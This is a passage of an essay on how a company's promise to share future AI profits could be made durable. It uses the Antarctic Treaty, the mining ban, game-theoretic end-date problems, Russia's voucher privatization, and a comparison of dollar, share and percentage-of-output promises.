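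Moorhouse suggests that the review clause may have made the treaty possible, because the signatories didn't know what Antarctica's resources would be worth. The 30 years ended in 1991, and no state asked for a review.

The treaty stays in force while its members argue, so a state gains nothing by stalling. Its weakness is the right to leave, which gives the most leverage to whichever state would do best alone. If our company had the same right, it could propose a cut, wait four years and withdraw.

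Antarctica also shows how quickly agreed terms can look wrong. In June 1988 the treaty's leading members adopted a convention that would have allowed some mining under strict rules. Less than a year later Australia refused to sign it, and in October 1991 the members banned mining instead, as the Australian Antarctic Program's *The Madrid Protocol* recounts. The ban has no end date, although many people think it runs out in 2048. From that year a state can call a review conference, but lifting the ban would still require the consent of every state that had a full vote in 1991. Members who had changed their own minds within about three years thus made the ban very hard for their successors to lift.

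### Limited terms

A promise could instead cover a set period. Moorhouse considers a deal between great powers that covers only the resources they could use within 20 years, with new talks near the end. He warns that the side that is stronger by then will get better terms, and that both sides may race to be the stronger one.

The formula for cooperation between rivals shows how an end date can undo a deal. With *n* rounds left, keeping the deal pays only if

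*g* ≤ (*c* − *d*) × (*δ* + *δ*² + … + *δⁿ*),

where *g* is the gain from a breach, *c* and *d* are what a later round is worth with and without cooperation, and *δ* discounts later rounds. With the same numbers as before (*c* = 10, *d* = 6 and *δ* = 0.9), a breach that gains 20 never pays if the deal has no end date. With eight rounds left the right-hand side is 20.5, and with seven it is 18.8, so a breach now pays. Both sides can foresee this. With eight rounds left they therefore have no further cooperation to protect, and the same reasoning carries back to the day they signed.

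Real governments don't calculate so precisely, and they may expect to renew. One remedy is to extend the term by a year every year, so that 20 years always remain. A party that wanted to leave would have to keep paying for two decades after it stopped extending the term, though the term would then have a fixed end date.

An end date also makes the beneficiaries' claim lose value as the date approaches, as Madison predicted for all property under Jefferson's plan. At 5% interest, $12 a year is worth $240 today if it continues forever, about $93 if it has ten years left, and about $11 if it has one year left. The beneficiaries would have the least to bargain with when they needed to negotiate a renewal.

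### Caps and grounds for voiding

Moorhouse suggests that society could limit the harm from a bad bargain by stopping anyone from committing more than, say, 10% of their eventual claim on future resources. He has individuals in mind, but a deal between great powers would also keep much of its benefit under such a cap. In his example, two powers have an even chance of winning 10,000 units. If the winner could promise no more than 1,000, the deal would be worth about as much to each side as a guaranteed 3,000, compared with 100 for no deal and 5,000 for an even split.

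But the winner would then have nine times as much as the loser, and might be strong enough to keep the 1,000 as well. An even split would cost the winner more, but the loser would be better able to enforce it.

The parties could also agree in advance when a deal becomes void. Courts already release people from some contracts because of duress, mistake or grossly unfair terms, though only in extreme cases. Moorhouse would allow broader grounds. For example, the parties could name a future AI model and agree to cancel the deal if that model judges the deal to have been badly conceived, given what they could have known at the time.

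Our company would have a strong incentive to bring such a case. It could argue that nobody would have promised a tenth of the profits if they had known how large the profits would be. But the promise was meant for exactly that situation, so a judge would have to recognize the argument as regret about the outcome rather than evidence of a mistake. The judge might also be a model that the company had built. A safer clause would let a judge correct a bad term without canceling the rest, because canceling the whole promise would leave the beneficiaries to negotiate again from nothing.

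### Russia's vouchers

Beneficiaries can also lose what they were promised by selling it. In October 1992 the Russian government began giving citizens vouchers that they could exchange for shares in state companies. Lieberman and Nellis (1995) report in the World Bank volume *Russia* that everyone was entitled to one for 25 rubles, whatever their age or income. About 95% of Russians had collected theirs within four months. Russians could sell their vouchers for cash, which Czechs and Slovaks could not do with theirs.

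Moorhouse writes that most Russians sold their vouchers almost immediately for trivial sums, leaving a few insiders with extreme wealth. But a poll reported in The Moscow Times' *Jury Is Out On Voucher Privatization* in June 1994, as the program was ending, found that only 30% had sold their vouchers, while 12% had given them away, 12% had done nothing with them and about 46% had invested them. Some who invested lost everything when unlicensed funds collapsed and the directors disappeared with the money.

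A ban on selling vouchers would not have stopped managers and workers from taking majority stakes in most companies. More than 70% of the companies chose a scheme that let staff buy 51% of the shares, at a price based on book values that inflation had made far too low. By the summer of 1993, they had majority stakes in two-thirds of the companies that had been or were being privatized, according to *State Power, Institutional Change, and the Politics of Privatization in Russia*.

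The long-run result was very unequal. *From Soviets to Oligarchs* (Novokmet, Piketty and Zucman, 2017) finds that the recorded financial assets of Russian households were worth little more than 70% of a year's national income in 2008, no higher than in 1990 despite a stock market boom. Between 2005 and 2015, Russian billionaires' wealth equaled 25–40% of national income, compared with 5–15% in the United States, Germany and France.

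The program's designers had sensible reasons to allow sales. According to Lieberman and Nellis, the designers wanted to let people choose their own investments and let the poor spend the proceeds, expected a ban to create a black market, and wanted some large shareholders to emerge. A later World Bank review concluded that the Bank had put too much faith in vouchers and should have looked earlier for ways to bring in concentrated owners.

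Suppose our company gives everyone a right to an equal share of the tenth of its profits that it promised, when each share pays only 12 cents a year. At 5% interest, a buyer who expects no growth would pay $2.40 for that right. If profits then grow a hundredfold, the buyer collects $12 every year. A ban on sales would have protected the seller from the mistake of selling too early.

The same ban could hurt someone who fully understands the deal. Once the right pays $12 a year, a patient investor might value it at $240. A mother who needs medicine for her child, and can borrow only at 50% interest, would value it at $24. If someone offers her $100, a ban costs her $76 by her own reckoning. A compromise would let her sell only the next five years of payments, which are worth about $52 at 5% interest. She could buy the medicine, and her income would resume after five years.

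A right that belongs to each living person and can't be sold permanently can also include people born later, whereas Russian children born after the vouchers were distributed got none.

### Dollars, shares or a percentage

Russians with savings lost far more because their savings were held in rubles than they lost to any buyer. Consumer prices rose almost 5,000-fold between 1990 and 1996, according to Novokmet and colleagues, which made Soviet-era savings nearly worthless even if the banks repaid every ruble.

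A promise about AI wealth faces the same choice, and growth adds another problem. Suppose world output is $120 trillion and our company considers three promises, each worth $120 billion a year at first, or $15 a person. It could promise that amount in dollars, hand over shares that pay that much in dividends, or promise 0.1% of world output. The world economy then grows a hundredfold with no change in prices or population, but a rival takes all the company's customers and the company closes.

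| What the company promised | Yearly value per person after the growth | What the payment now depends on |
|---|---:|---|
| $120 billion a year | $15 | Someone else having guaranteed the debt |
| Shares in the company | $0 | Nothing can restore it |
| 0.1% of world output | $1,500 | Someone else having taken on the debt |

The dollar promise has shrunk from 0.1% of world output to 0.001%. If prices had also risen as they did in Russia, $15 would buy what 0.3 cents used to. The promise of shares would have done better if the beneficiaries' fund had sold some of them early and bought a small stake in every large company, including the rival.

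A promised percentage of world output keeps up with growth without being amended, so the parties could safely make it harder to change than a dollar amount. But no single company can credibly make such a promise, because its profits may fall while the world economy grows. Even under the Windfall Clause, a company that has closed owes nothing. A promise meant to outlast the company would have to bind its successors too, perhaps through a treaty requiring each year's largest AI companies to pay in proportion to their profits.

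Somebody would also have to measure world output. Today's statistics mostly count what people buy and sell, so if AI companies' machines built mostly for the companies' own use, official figures could greatly understate real production. The parties could fix the percentage and let an independent body update how it measures output, but the companies would then have good reason to try to control that body.
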